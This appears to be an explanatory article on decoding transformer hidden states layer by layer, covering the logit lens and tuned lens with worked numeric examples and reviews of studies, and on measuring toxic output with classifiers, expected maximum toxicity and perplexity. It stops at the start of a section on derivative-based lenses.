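# Reading large language models layer by layer: how token representations are decoded, and what that does for controlling toxic text

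## How a token is represented in each layer, and how toxic output is measured

Large language models are neural networks that predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nearly all of them use the transformer architecture, which represents each token as a vector (a long list of numbers) and revises that vector in a series of layers. The model uses the final vector to predict the next token. The intermediate vectors are called hidden states, or token representations. Their numbers have no labels, so researchers have developed methods for decoding them into something a person can interpret, to find out what a model has computed by a given layer. This work is part of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output.

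Toxic text, which includes insults, threats and abuse, is a convenient test case for these methods because developers want less of it and automatic classifiers can score it in bulk. Researchers can test whether a model's hidden states contain information about toxicity, and then whether changing those states makes the output less toxic. These experiments require access to a model's internals, so most use models with public weights and up to about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

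### From token to prediction

In a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for text generation, each position can use information from earlier positions but not later ones. When the model receives "She poured the coffee into the", only the last position, the second "the", has access to the whole phrase, so the model predicts the next token from that position.

The model begins by looking up the token's embedding, a vector of d numbers from a table that it learned in training. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) says that d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The table has one entry for "the", wherever the word occurs, so the embedding alone contains no information about coffee. The paper also considers a transformer with no layers, which predicts the next token directly from the embedding. It can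 learn only which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack", and this is little help in predicting what comes after "the".

Each layer's attention block brings in context by moving information between positions. It contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes weights for the current position and all earlier ones by comparing a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each of these positions. The head then extracts another vector from each position, takes the weighted sum, and adds the result to the current position's vector. A head that put most of its weight on "coffee" would copy some information about coffee into the vector at "the".

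Next comes the MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately:

MLP(h) = W_2 σ(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2

The matrix W_1 turns the vector h into the activations of a larger number of neurons, typically four times d. The function σ is nonlinear; the original transformer used one that sets negative values to zero. W_2 turns the result back into d numbers. Equivalently, each neuron has one fixed vector, its column of W_2, and the block outputs the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation, plus the constant b_2. In the coffee example, some neurons might respond to the combination of pouring and a liquid and add vectors that make words for containers more likely.

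Both blocks add their output to the existing vector and leave the rest of it in place. One full layer therefore makes this update:

h_(l+1) = h_l + Attention(h_l) + MLP(h_l + Attention(h_l))

Here h_l is the hidden state after l layers, and h_0 is the embedding. The MLP block's input includes what attention has just added. The formula omits the normalisation step that rescales each block's input in most current models. Elhage and colleagues call the running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and blocks "read" from it and "write" to it.

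After the last layer, L, a final normalisation rescales h_L, and the unembedding matrix W_U turns it into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Vocabularies are large, from about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 to over 250,000 in the multilingual model BLOOM. Each logit is the dot product of the normalised hidden state with a vector that belongs to that token, so it is high when the two point the same way. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

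p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If the vocabulary held only "cup", "mug" and "sink", with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again.

### Why a middle layer might be decodable at all

In a classical feed-forward network, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, each layer replaces the representation that the previous one produced. There would be little reason to expect the vector at layer 12 to use the same code as the vector at layer 30. In a transformer the layers add to a shared vector, and the update formula unrolls into a sum:

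h_L = h_0 + (everything the attention and MLP blocks add in layers 1 to L)

The hidden state at a middle layer is a partial sum of the same series. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) express the model's logits as the result of adding all later updates to h_l, then applying the final normalisation and W_U. Setting the later updates to zero gives the logit lens, which reads layer l with the model's own output machinery. Because the hidden state has the same length d at every layer, the logit lens always returns tokens, but they may not be meaningful.

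Whatever a block adds to the stream stays there unless a later block cancels it. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of transformers for tabular data, describes the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that layers refine one representation step by step rather than learning an entirely new one each time. If language models work like this, the partial sum at a middle layer is a rough version of the final prediction.

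The additive stream makes it reasonable to try decoding a middle layer, but does not guarantee that this will work. Ordinary training penalises errors only in the final prediction, so a middle layer can hold information in a form that later blocks must convert before the unembedding matrix can use it. Belrose and colleagues also worry that the later updates may be far from zero on average. In that case, the network may depend on that average as a constant offset, and dropping it gives the unembedding matrix a kind of vector it never receives in normal operation.

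### Directions, and the difference between observing and intervening

A hidden state is a point in a d-dimensional space, and much work on toxicity assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, projecting a hidden state onto the direction should measure roughly how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting multiples of the direction should change the model's behaviour accordingly.

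Suppose, in two dimensions, that the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, stands for toxicity, and a hidden state is (2, 1). The projection of the hidden state onto the direction is their dot product, 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2 times the direction from the hidden state removes the toxic component and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The part of the hidden state perpendicular to the direction doesn't change. If a concept takes up several directions, the same operations apply to the subspace they span, which is the set of all their linear combinations.

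Such a direction need not line up with any single coordinate. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole residual stream, together with the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behavior, so there is no reason to expect one particular number in the list to represent toxicity. A model may also represent more concepts than it has dimensions. Their directions then cannot all be perpendicular, and removing one will slightly disturb others. Barez and colleagues treat this idea, the superposition hypothesis, as unproven for large language models. They regard the linear hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found representations that no single direction describes. The existence of a "toxic direction" is therefore a working assumption that each experiment has to test.

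Computing the projection of 2 in the example is an observation, because it doesn't change the model. Subtracting the direction is an intervention, in which the researcher changes hidden states or weights, lets the model continue, and looks at what it writes. An observation can show that a hidden state contains information, but not that the model uses it. For instance, a hidden state after an abusive sentence might encode that the sentence was abusive, and a classifier trained on hidden states could detect this even if no later block used it. Belrose and colleagues argue for causal tests for this reason. They hold that an interpretation of a network should predict what happens when someone changes its activations or weights, and that this matters especially for trained classifiers, which can rely on features unrelated to the model's own performance.

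The results of interventions can also be ambiguous. If the output stays the same after a researcher removes a component, the component may not have been contributing to it, or later layers may have compensated for the loss. *Is One Layer Enough?* lists this "self-repair" as a problem that any removal experiment must account for. If the output becomes less toxic, the change may have acted on toxicity specifically, or it may have damaged the model's ability to write anything. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to measure toxicity and, separately, how well the model still handles language.

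### What counts as toxic

Most of this research takes its definition of toxic text from the Perspective API, an online toxicity-scoring service that Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched in 2017. The API defines toxic text as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. *Aligned Probing* (Waldis, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition and six of the service's attributes: general toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity, threat and sexually explicit language.

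The definition depends on how readers would react. It includes ordinary rudeness, so it is broader than hate speech, which targets people for protected characteristics such as race or religion. But it excludes much harmful text, such as polite instructions for making a weapon, because that text would not drive anyone out of a conversation. Making a model less toxic in this sense therefore does not necessarily make it safer in other ways.

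The service takes a short piece of text and returns a score between 0 and 1. By convention, researchers count text scoring above 0.5 as toxic. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) describes the model behind the scores as a neural network trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites, and interprets a score as the probability that a text is toxic. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) rejects that interpretation because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, unlike real collections of text. It is safer to use the scores to compare texts than to read them as probabilities, though the classifier's known biases, for example against some dialects, affect comparisons too.

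### From prompts to a single number

To measure a model's toxicity, researchers give it the beginnings of sentences and score what it writes next. The standard collection of prompts is RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues built from a large corpus of English web pages linked from Reddit. They scored sentences with the Perspective API and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, because a random sample of web text would contain few toxic sentences. They then split each of the 100,000 sentences in half, used the first half as the prompt, and scored each half separately. The prompts average about twelve tokens. Roughly 22,000 of them are toxic and 77,000 are not. The non-toxic prompts matter because they can reveal when a model produces toxic text without a toxic prompt.

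A model's output varies from one run to the next, so a single continuation says little about what it might write. Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 continuations per prompt, of up to 20 tokens each. They used nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of likely candidates whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 0.9. From the scores they computed the expected maximum toxicity (EMT): take the highest score among the continuations of each prompt, then average these maxima over all prompts. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual successor, gives the same quantity as a formula, which in slightly fuller notation reads:

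EMT = (1/N) × Σ_p max_i t(c_(p,i))

N is the number of prompts, c_(p,i) is the i-th continuation of prompt p, and t is the toxicity score.

Suppose there are two prompts and, to keep things short, three continuations of each.

| | Continuation 1 | Continuation 2 | Continuation 3 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Prompt B | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The EMT is (0.70 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.50, while the plain average of all six scores is about 0.24. EMT measures the worst a model does in a fixed number of attempts, so it can stay the same when less toxic continuations improve. For example, if an intervention reduced prompt A's first two scores to zero, the EMT would still be 0.50. Papers often also report toxicity probability, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, which here is one in two, or 0.5.

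EMT depends on how many continuations the model generates per prompt, because an extra continuation can raise a prompt's maximum toxicity but never lower it. Waldis and colleagues sample 25 continuations, while *PolygloToxicityPrompts* samples 10, each of up to 512 tokens. EMT values from studies with such different settings are not comparable, even with the same scorer.

A model that answered every prompt with the word "the" repeated twenty times would presumably get an excellent EMT. Perplexity guards against this. It measures how badly a model predicts a given text:

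perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ_t log p(x_t | earlier tokens))

T is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three successive tokens, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen evenly among four options each time. Researchers usually compute perplexity on ordinary human-written text before and after an intervention. A small rise suggests that the model's general language ability is intact, while a large rise means that any fall in toxicity may be a side effect of damage to the model. Because perplexity averages over many tokens, it can miss damage to a specific ability.

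### After the Perspective API

Most of these numbers come from a service that Jigsaw will run only until 31 December 2026, with no direct help for users who need to migrate, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access after February 2026, so only existing users can still get scores.

No single replacement for Perspective has taken over. Hartmann and colleagues review the main candidates. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into thirteen fixed categories, but the model behind it can change without the user knowing. Llama Guard, from Meta, and ShieldGemma, from Google, are language models with public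 weights that classify text using a written policy supplied by the user. This makes them flexible, but it also means that two laboratories with different policies are measuring different things. Hartmann and colleagues find no available classifier that has both a fixed, citable version and clear documentation of what it measures and where that measure stops applying.

Hartmann and colleagues have also released Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, as a baseline for later comparison. The archive is of limited use for intervention experiments, because the model writes new continuations after every intervention and the archive has no scores for them. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with public weights reported alongside them. An EMT from one of those classifiers will not be on the same scale as the Perspective-based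 figures in earlier papers, so a fair comparison would require rerunning the older methods and scoring their output with the same classifier.

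## Decoding each layer with the model's own output vocabulary

The logit lens is the simplest way to decode a hidden state from the middle of a model. It skips the remaining layers and treats the state as if it came from the last one. This gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so a person can read the state as a ranked list of words. If insults ranked at the top of that list before the model wrote anything, a developer would have early warning of toxic output. But researchers have mostly used the lens on other tasks, such as counting letters and changing scripts, with mixed results.

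### The calculation

To apply the lens, a researcher runs the model once on a piece of text and saves the hidden state at every layer and position. For each saved state h_l, the researcher computes:

p_l = softmax(W_U Norm(h_l))

Norm is the model's final normalisation, and p_l is a probability distribution over the vocabulary. The method needs no training, because Norm and W_U are already part of the model. The results are usually shown in a grid with one row per layer, one column per position, and the most probable token in each cell. Each column contains candidates for the token after its position. In "She poured the coffee into the", the column at "coffee" contains candidates for the word after "coffee", and the last column contains candidates for the word after the final "the", such as "cup".

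At the last layer, the formula is the model's own output step, so the lens must reproduce the model's actual predictions. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of instructions not to use a particular word, checks this for every prompt.

In a small example, a model has two-dimensional hidden states and a vocabulary of three words. Their vectors in W_U are (1, 0) for "kind", (0, 1) for "rude" and (0.5, 0.5) for "the". The example omits normalisation to keep the arithmetic short. At some position, the state is (1, 2) after a middle layer and (3, 1) after a late one. Each logit is the dot product of the state and a word's vector, so the logit of "the" at the middle layer is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5.

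| | "kind" | "rude" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle state (1, 2), logits | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Middle state (1, 2), probabilities | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Late state (3, 1), logits | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Late state (3, 1), probabilities | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

"Rude" leads at the middle layer with about half the probability. The remaining blocks then add (2, −1) to the state, and "rude" drops to last place. If the model always picks its most probable token, it writes "kind", and someone who reads only the output can't tell that "rude" was ahead earlier. The lead means only that the middle state had a larger dot product with the vector for "rude" than with the vectors for the other two words. That isn't enough to conclude that the model thought of a rude word and held it back.

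### What the lens showed in GPT-2

The method comes from *interpreting GPT*, a blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020), who applied it to the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers and hidden states of 1,600 numbers. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens at the start and to score them at the end. The vectors at both ends can therefore be read as tokens, and nostalgebraist asked whether the ones in the middle can be too.

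On a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the earliest layers sometimes decoded to nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses with the right part of speech or style, and then better ones. After "an aut", the top guess was "oreceptor" in the middle layers and the correct "oregressive" in later ones. After "model with 175", the top guess was "million" for some layers, but the final prediction was a comma, when the correct answer was "billion". The model's final prediction usually ranked near the top by the middle layers, even when it wasn't yet first.

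The input token, on the other hand, seemed to vanish. After the first layer, the distribution was already closer to the final output than to the input, though nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change from one to the other. Two commenters then pointed out that the measure of closeness, the KL divergence, depends on which distribution one starts from. Measured from the input, the jump was much smaller. The input token also often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,000, which is too low to appear in a grid of top tokens but far from random.

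A test with a repeated phrase supports the same conclusion. The text contained "when people say plasma" and, a sentence later, "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted a second "plasma", but the word became the top guess only in the last few layers. Since the model was copying the word, information about it must have been available somewhere all along, but in a form or at a position where the top guesses for the next token didn't include it.

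nostalgebraist also explains why the trick works at all. Part of the answer is the additive residual stream. The other part is weight decay, a training penalty that grows with the square of each weight. One change of size 1 costs 1, while two changes of size 0.5 cost 0.25 each, or 0.5 together. Training therefore favours many small adjustments over a few large ones, and the state drifts gradually towards its final form. But one could build a model that performs exactly the same computation as GPT-2 and also rotates the hidden state at every layer. All the information would survive, and the lens would return gibberish. Legible middle layers are a by-product of how people train transformers, and nothing guarantees them.

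The lens works on any vector of the right length in the right coordinates, so it can also decode parts of a layer. *VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) used it to follow GPT-2 through the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". One attention block raised the probability of "Tokyo" from below 1% to 25%. Of the block's two heads with the largest output, one decoded to Japanese concepts such as "Yamato" and the other to "cities", which offers a plausible explanation of how the block produced its answer.

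### Answers that lose out in the last layers

Language models are bad at counting letters. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters from Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Google's Gemma 2 families. The models had to supply the next token after prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often across 10,000 prompts, and the models scored close to 33%, which is what guessing would give. The Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" almost every time, while the Llama models spread their answers about evenly.

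Yet the hidden states contained the right count. Datta and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a hidden state, on the last token of the word in question. In most layers, the probes identified the count more than 80% of the time on words outside their training data, whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. At the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, probes on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed below 80%, so some of the information apparently did not reach that position.

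The team then used the logit lens to help locate where the answer goes wrong. At each layer, they subtracted the probability of the correct answer from that of the answer the model eventually gave. On about 100 prompts that each model got wrong, the final layer raised the probability of the model's habitual answer by about 30% in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 7% in the Llama model of the same size. In a finer breakdown for Qwen, the second-to-last layer's MLP block contributed 4%, the last layer's attention heads 9% and its MLP block 8%, which together come to less than the 30% total. In Llama, the last MLP block accounted for nearly all of the effect.

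Datta and colleagues conclude that the late layers actively suppress the correct answer. The lens readings alone aren't enough to establish this, because the gap in probability can widen without any suppression. For example, a middle layer might give "1" a probability of 0.02 and "2" a probability of 0.01, with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest. If the final layer concentrates the distribution on numbers and raises the two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.3, the gap widens from 0.01 to 0.3, even though both probabilities have increased 30-fold.

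Activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, provides some further support. The team ran the model on a normal prompt and on one with a different word or letter, then copied activations from the normal run into the altered one to see which restored the original answer. Copying the activation of one attention head in Qwen's last layer moved the model 10 to 15% further from that answer, on a scale where 100% is full restoration. This suggests that the head suppresses the correct answer, though the team considers patching less precise than the lens at isolating suppression. Larger models and versions trained to follow instructions showed the same pattern in their late layers.

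*Semantic Gravity Wells* shows more clearly a token's probability rising and then falling. It traces the probability of a forbidden word through a 28-layer model that has been instructed not to use it. The probability stays near zero up to layer 21, then rises from layer 22 onwards whether or not the model ends up following the instruction. In runs where the model follows the instruction, the probability peaks around layer 25 and then falls, while in the others it keeps rising. Without the instruction, the curves for the same two groups of prompts are almost identical, which ties the late fall to the instruction. The letter-counting study could not make that link for its own effect. Because the probability at first rises in both groups, a developer who saw it rising at layer 23 couldn't yet conclude that the model would output the word.

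*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports a case closer to offensive text, from a workshop where thirteen philosophy graduate students explored Llama-3.1-8B with the lens. One student typed the pairs "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress", followed by "pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly before the final layer predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student reasonably wondered how to get from this to a general claim about the model. The grid doesn't show whether "steward" reflects a stereotype about women in aviation or a loose association between pilots and other people who work on planes. Telling these apart would take many more prompts, including some with no reference to gender.

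### English and Latin letters on the way to something else

When a model translates the French "fleur" into Chinese, its middle layers tend to decode to English words. Chris Wendler and colleagues studied this pattern in 2024, and *Week 1*, a page from a Northeastern University interpretability course, uses it to show how hard a lens reading is to interpret. The model may be translating by way of English. But the unembedding matrix may also turn almost any vector into English tokens, because the training text was mostly English, or the pattern may come from how the model splits words into tokens. *Week 1* also notes that, even if the English content is real, there is no causal evidence that the model uses it.

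Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, found a similar pattern in writing systems. They gave models a word in one script and asked for the same word in another, with five worked examples in the prompt. When Llama-2-13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, the lens returned pieces of the word in Latin letters ("ka", "adu" and "va") between layers 20 and 40, before Devanagari characters replaced them.

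The team measured how often a piece of the romanised word had a probability above 0.1 as the model generated its answer, testing about 130 words at each of the last ten layers. Romanised pieces appeared at noticeable rates for all five target scripts (Arabic, Telugu, Devanagari, Cyrillic and Greek). The pattern held in Llama models and in Aya, a multilingual family from Cohere, at sizes from 8 to 70 billion parameters.

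The measure counts only pieces of the right word, so a general bias towards Latin letters would not easily explain this result. Other choices are more open to question. Gurgurov and colleagues counted pieces only in the last ten layers because the romanised pieces were legible there in individual examples, and the threshold of 0.1 is arbitrary. They treat the readings as a sign that the romanised form can be decoded, not as direct causal evidence.

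They ran a causal test on attention heads instead. In Llama-3.1-8B, they took the activations of five heads from a run on a Hindi prompt in Devanagari and copied them into a run on the same prompt in Latin letters. When they did this at every generated token, the answer switched to Devanagari on every test prompt. When they did it only at the first token, 36% of the answers switched. Five randomly chosen heads never had this effect. The original five heads clearly help control the output script, but the experiment doesn't test whether the romanised word is itself a step in the computation. That would require replacing the romanised word midway with a different one and checking whether the Devanagari output changed to match.

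### When a prediction takes shape

The lens can also give a rough measure of how many layers a model takes to settle on an answer. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (Kongmanee, 2025) uses a task in which a model must answer a question from several documents, only one of them relevant. The paper records the first layer at which the correct answer is the top token and the layer from which it stays on top. The refinement depth is the difference between the two, so an answer that first leads at layer 20, loses the lead and regains it for good at layer 28 has a refinement depth of 8.

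Averaged over ten runs, refinement depth was greatest when the relevant document was in the middle of the prompt and smallest when it was near the beginning or end. Accuracy followed the opposite pattern and was lowest with the document in the middle. In those cases, the correct answer took many more layers to become stable, although it did not first appear much later. Kongmanee interprets the extra layers as extra refinement, but they might equally reflect a weak signal competing with answers suggested by the other documents. The paper doesn't name the model behind the curves and includes no intervention, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

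*Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) provides firmer evidence about timing, from experiments that don't use the lens. Haim and McNamee gave three open models 144 calendar problems of the form "Four months from May is". Counting only the scores of the twelve month names, Llama 3.1 8B got 95% of them right, Mistral 7B 85% and Qwen 2.5 7B 70%.

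They then tried to change the model's answers in two ways. The first was to change the question from "May" to "June". They averaged the hidden states at each word over many prompts and added the difference to the state at "May". If this works, the model's answer should move from "September" towards "October". The second was to change the answer directly, by taking the difference between the last-token states of prompts that the model answers with "September" and with "October", and adding it at the last token. Changing the question worked mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, and changing the answer mainly in the last third.

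This result helps explain why the lens often shows so little before the late layers. For much of the model's depth, the state at the last position may not yet contain a prediction that the unembedding matrix can decode. This is consistent with *Semantic Gravity Wells*, where the forbidden word's probability stayed near zero for roughly three quarters of the layers. An empty reading at layer 10 is therefore poor evidence that the model has no relevant information at that layer. The information may be at another position, or not yet in the form of a next-token prediction.

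Haim and McNamee also separated the direction of the last token's state from its length. Changing only the direction in the last third of the layers was enough to change the answer, but changing only the length had no effect in any layer. The three-word example suggests why, since doubling the middle state from (1, 2) to (2, 4) raises the probability of "rude" from 0.51 to 0.67 but doesn't change the order of the three words. All these results come from one kind of arithmetic problem in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the boundary between the two phases may lie elsewhere in other tasks.

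### Where the readings go wrong

The lens is least reliable at early layers. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the lens's top token with the actual next token over 204,800 tokens of text in a 12-layer model. The two match 3.0% of the time after the first layer, 8.6% after the sixth, 22.7% after the ninth and 39.0% after the last. Some easy predictions, such as "Lincoln" after "Abraham", rank first from the first layer onward. The first-layer score is low partly because the lens misses predictive information that the layer's states already contain. A tuned lens, which adds a trained correction for each layer, reaches 9.0% after the first layer of this model and the same 39.0% after the last.

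Even with a tuned lens, which corrects the reading of each layer, early layers mostly decode to placeholder tokens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied tuned lenses to Pythia-6.9B, an open research model. More than 75% of the top tokens at the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia, and about 80% of those differed from the final layer's top token. Early layers have little context, so common words are the best available prediction, and decoding "the" there reveals little about the sentence.

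The lens can be wrong because different layers may represent the same thing in different ways, which Belrose and colleagues call representational drift. In the three-word example, suppose the middle layer stored its two numbers in the opposite order and the next layer swapped them back. The same information would then be (2, 1) instead of (1, 2), and the lens would give "kind" a probability of 0.51 and "rude" 0.19, but the model's output would not change. Katz and Belinkov found a similar problem inside attention blocks. When they decoded the raw output of attention heads in GPT-2-medium, the top tokens had no relation to those of the block as a whole. When they first multiplied that output by the matrix the model uses to write to the residual stream, the two sets of tokens began to overlap.

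The lens works poorly on some models. Belrose and colleagues found nothing interpretable before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model similar in design to GPT-3. In BLOOM and in OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, the top token was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. The input seemed to disappear at once in GPT-2, but this doesn't hold for transformers in general. A 2021 variant that passes the intermediate state through the model's last layer before decoding it only partly improved the results for GPT-Neo.

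A lens can return sensible words and still be biased. Belrose and colleagues compared the lens's average probabilities over a large amount of text with the model's own. An unbiased lens would give each token the same average probability as the model does. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. A difference of four bits means, roughly, that the lens gives the tokens the model normally produces a sixteenth of their proper share. On the same measure, the outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models in the study, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by 0.0068 bits.

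Bias undermines the comparison between the rows of the grid and a person changing their mind. A rational person's beliefs shouldn't move in a direction that others can predict, because anyone who knew the direction could bet against them and win. With a biased lens, the decoded predictions do move predictably. Suppose that in the three-word model the later blocks add about (2, −1) whatever the text is. Then "rude" will lose ground between the middle and late layers in every sentence, including ones about the weather, so its lead at the middle layer is no sign of hostility. A researcher who finds insults in a model's middle layers therefore needs to know how high the same words rank on harmless text.

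The vocabulary also limits the lens, which scores one token at a time. "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. For words like this, *Semantic Gravity Wells* follows only the first token, which many other words may share. Llama 3's tokenizer breaks Devanagari characters into separate bytes, which made its grid too fragmented to read, so Gurgurov and colleagues used the older Llama 2 for their illustration. Lincroft and colleagues saw that the lens works best when a prompt has a single predictable continuation, which toxic text often lacks. "Nobody would miss you" is cruel, but none of its words is offensive, so there is no obvious token to look for. The lens is better suited to slurs and swear words than to the rest of what a toxicity classifier scores.

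### Whether the model uses a readable token

The lens reads the model's states without changing them, so it doesn't test what role the decoded tokens play, as Barez and colleagues point out. A token can rank first without affecting later computation, and a state can affect the output through information that isn't at the top of the list.

Lincroft and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with two prompts, one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. At layer 20, the state at "Tower" decodes to "France" first and "Paris" third. When they copied this state into the Colosseum prompt at the same layer, the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". Someone who looked only at the top token would have expected the state to contribute a country rather than a city.

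Researchers can also test whether a readable token matters by removing it. In the three-word example, "rude" is the most prominent word at the middle layer, and taking its component out of the middle state (1, 2) leaves (1, 0). If the later blocks still add (2, −1), the final state is (3, −1). The model then still writes "kind", but the probability of that word rises from 0.67 to 0.87. In a real model, the later blocks may compensate for the removal, so the researcher has to run them to see its effect.

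## Correcting for the way representations change between layers

The logit lens can misread any layer that uses different coordinates from the final layer. For example, if a middle layer of the three-word model stores its two numbers in reverse order, the lens decodes the state (1, 2) as "rude". Swapping the numbers back before decoding gives (2, 1), which the lens correctly decodes as "kind".

Swapping two numbers is the same as multiplying the state by a matrix with the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). In a real model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the matrix has almost 17 million entries. Nobody knows the right matrix in advance, but researchers can train it to predict the model's output, which gives the tuned lens, or calculate it from the model's derivatives, which gives the Jacobian lens. The two lenses can decode the same state to different words.

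### Training a correction for each layer

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues applies an affine map, meaning a matrix A_l and a constant vector b_l, before the model's own output step:

p_l = softmax(W_U Norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

Each layer has its own map, and the model itself stays fixed. Training starts from the logit lens, with A_l as the identity matrix and b_l as zero. It then adjusts both to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution p and the decoded one:

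KL(p, p_l) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / p_(l,i))

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. In the three-word model without swapped coordinates, the middle state is (1, 2), the later blocks add (2, −1), and the divergence between the logit lens reading and the final output is about 0.9 bits. If the later blocks add the same vector on every text, training can set b_l to (2, −1) and bring the divergence to zero.

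The lens is trained to match the model's own prediction rather than the word that came next, so training doesn't reward it for learning things about language that the model hasn't learned. Training also takes fairly little compute, at 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Belrose and colleagues found that learning a new unembedding matrix for each layer took many more steps and often gave worse predictions.

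In tests on the Pythia family and GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens's predictions had lower perplexity than the logit lens's at every layer and varied less between independently trained models. The tuned lens also had much less of the bias towards particular tokens that made logit lens readings hard to interpret.

The maps also give some idea of how gradually representations change. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, a map trained on one layer usually worked only slightly worse on nearby layers. The drop was smaller when the hidden states at the two layers varied in similar ways. Maps also carried over between related models. On conversations with Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B, a lens trained on LLaMA worked about as well as one trained on Vicuna. A researcher can therefore use one set of maps to compare a model before and after fine-tuning,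 provided its representations have not changed much.

Belrose and colleagues also checked whether their lens depends on the same information as the model. They searched for the directions in the hidden state that most affected the lens's output, then removed those directions from the model's own states. This tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too. So the lens relies at least partly on information the model uses, although this doesn't establish that a word it decodes at layer 10 is already represented there.

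### When the correction supplies the answer

In the three-word example, the trained constant turns the middle state (1, 2) into (3, 1), which the tuned lens decodes as "kind". This correctly predicts the output, as the lens was trained to do. But the middle state still points towards "rude", and the vector that will change this comes from blocks that have not run yet. A researcher using the lens to check whether the middle layer leaned towards an insult would therefore get the wrong answer.

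*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. In the early layers, the matrix part of the tuned lens was close to the identity, and nearly all of the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant. Because the constant is the same for every input, the improvement it brings carries no information about the particular text. A constant that favours common words could also explain why Gupta and colleagues found that the tuned lens decoded most first-layer states in Pythia to very frequent tokens.

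In later layers, the tuned lens tended to skip the intermediate steps. One prompt required the model to identify Mars from a description and then give its colour. From 38% of the way through the layers, the tuned lens returned "red", and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks.

This makes it difficult to tell which layer a computation happens in using a tuned lens. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, reports that the tuned lens revealed the abstract computation behind a prediction several layers earlier than the logit lens did. The model was a specially built transformer whose units work like logical operations on named features. Oskin attributes the difference to the middle layers using rotated coordinates, which the tuned lens rotates back. This is plausible, but the computation would also appear earlier if the lens were predicting the output before the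 model had computed it. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by changing the decoded concept at the earlier layer and checking whether the output changes to match.

### Calculating the correction from derivatives

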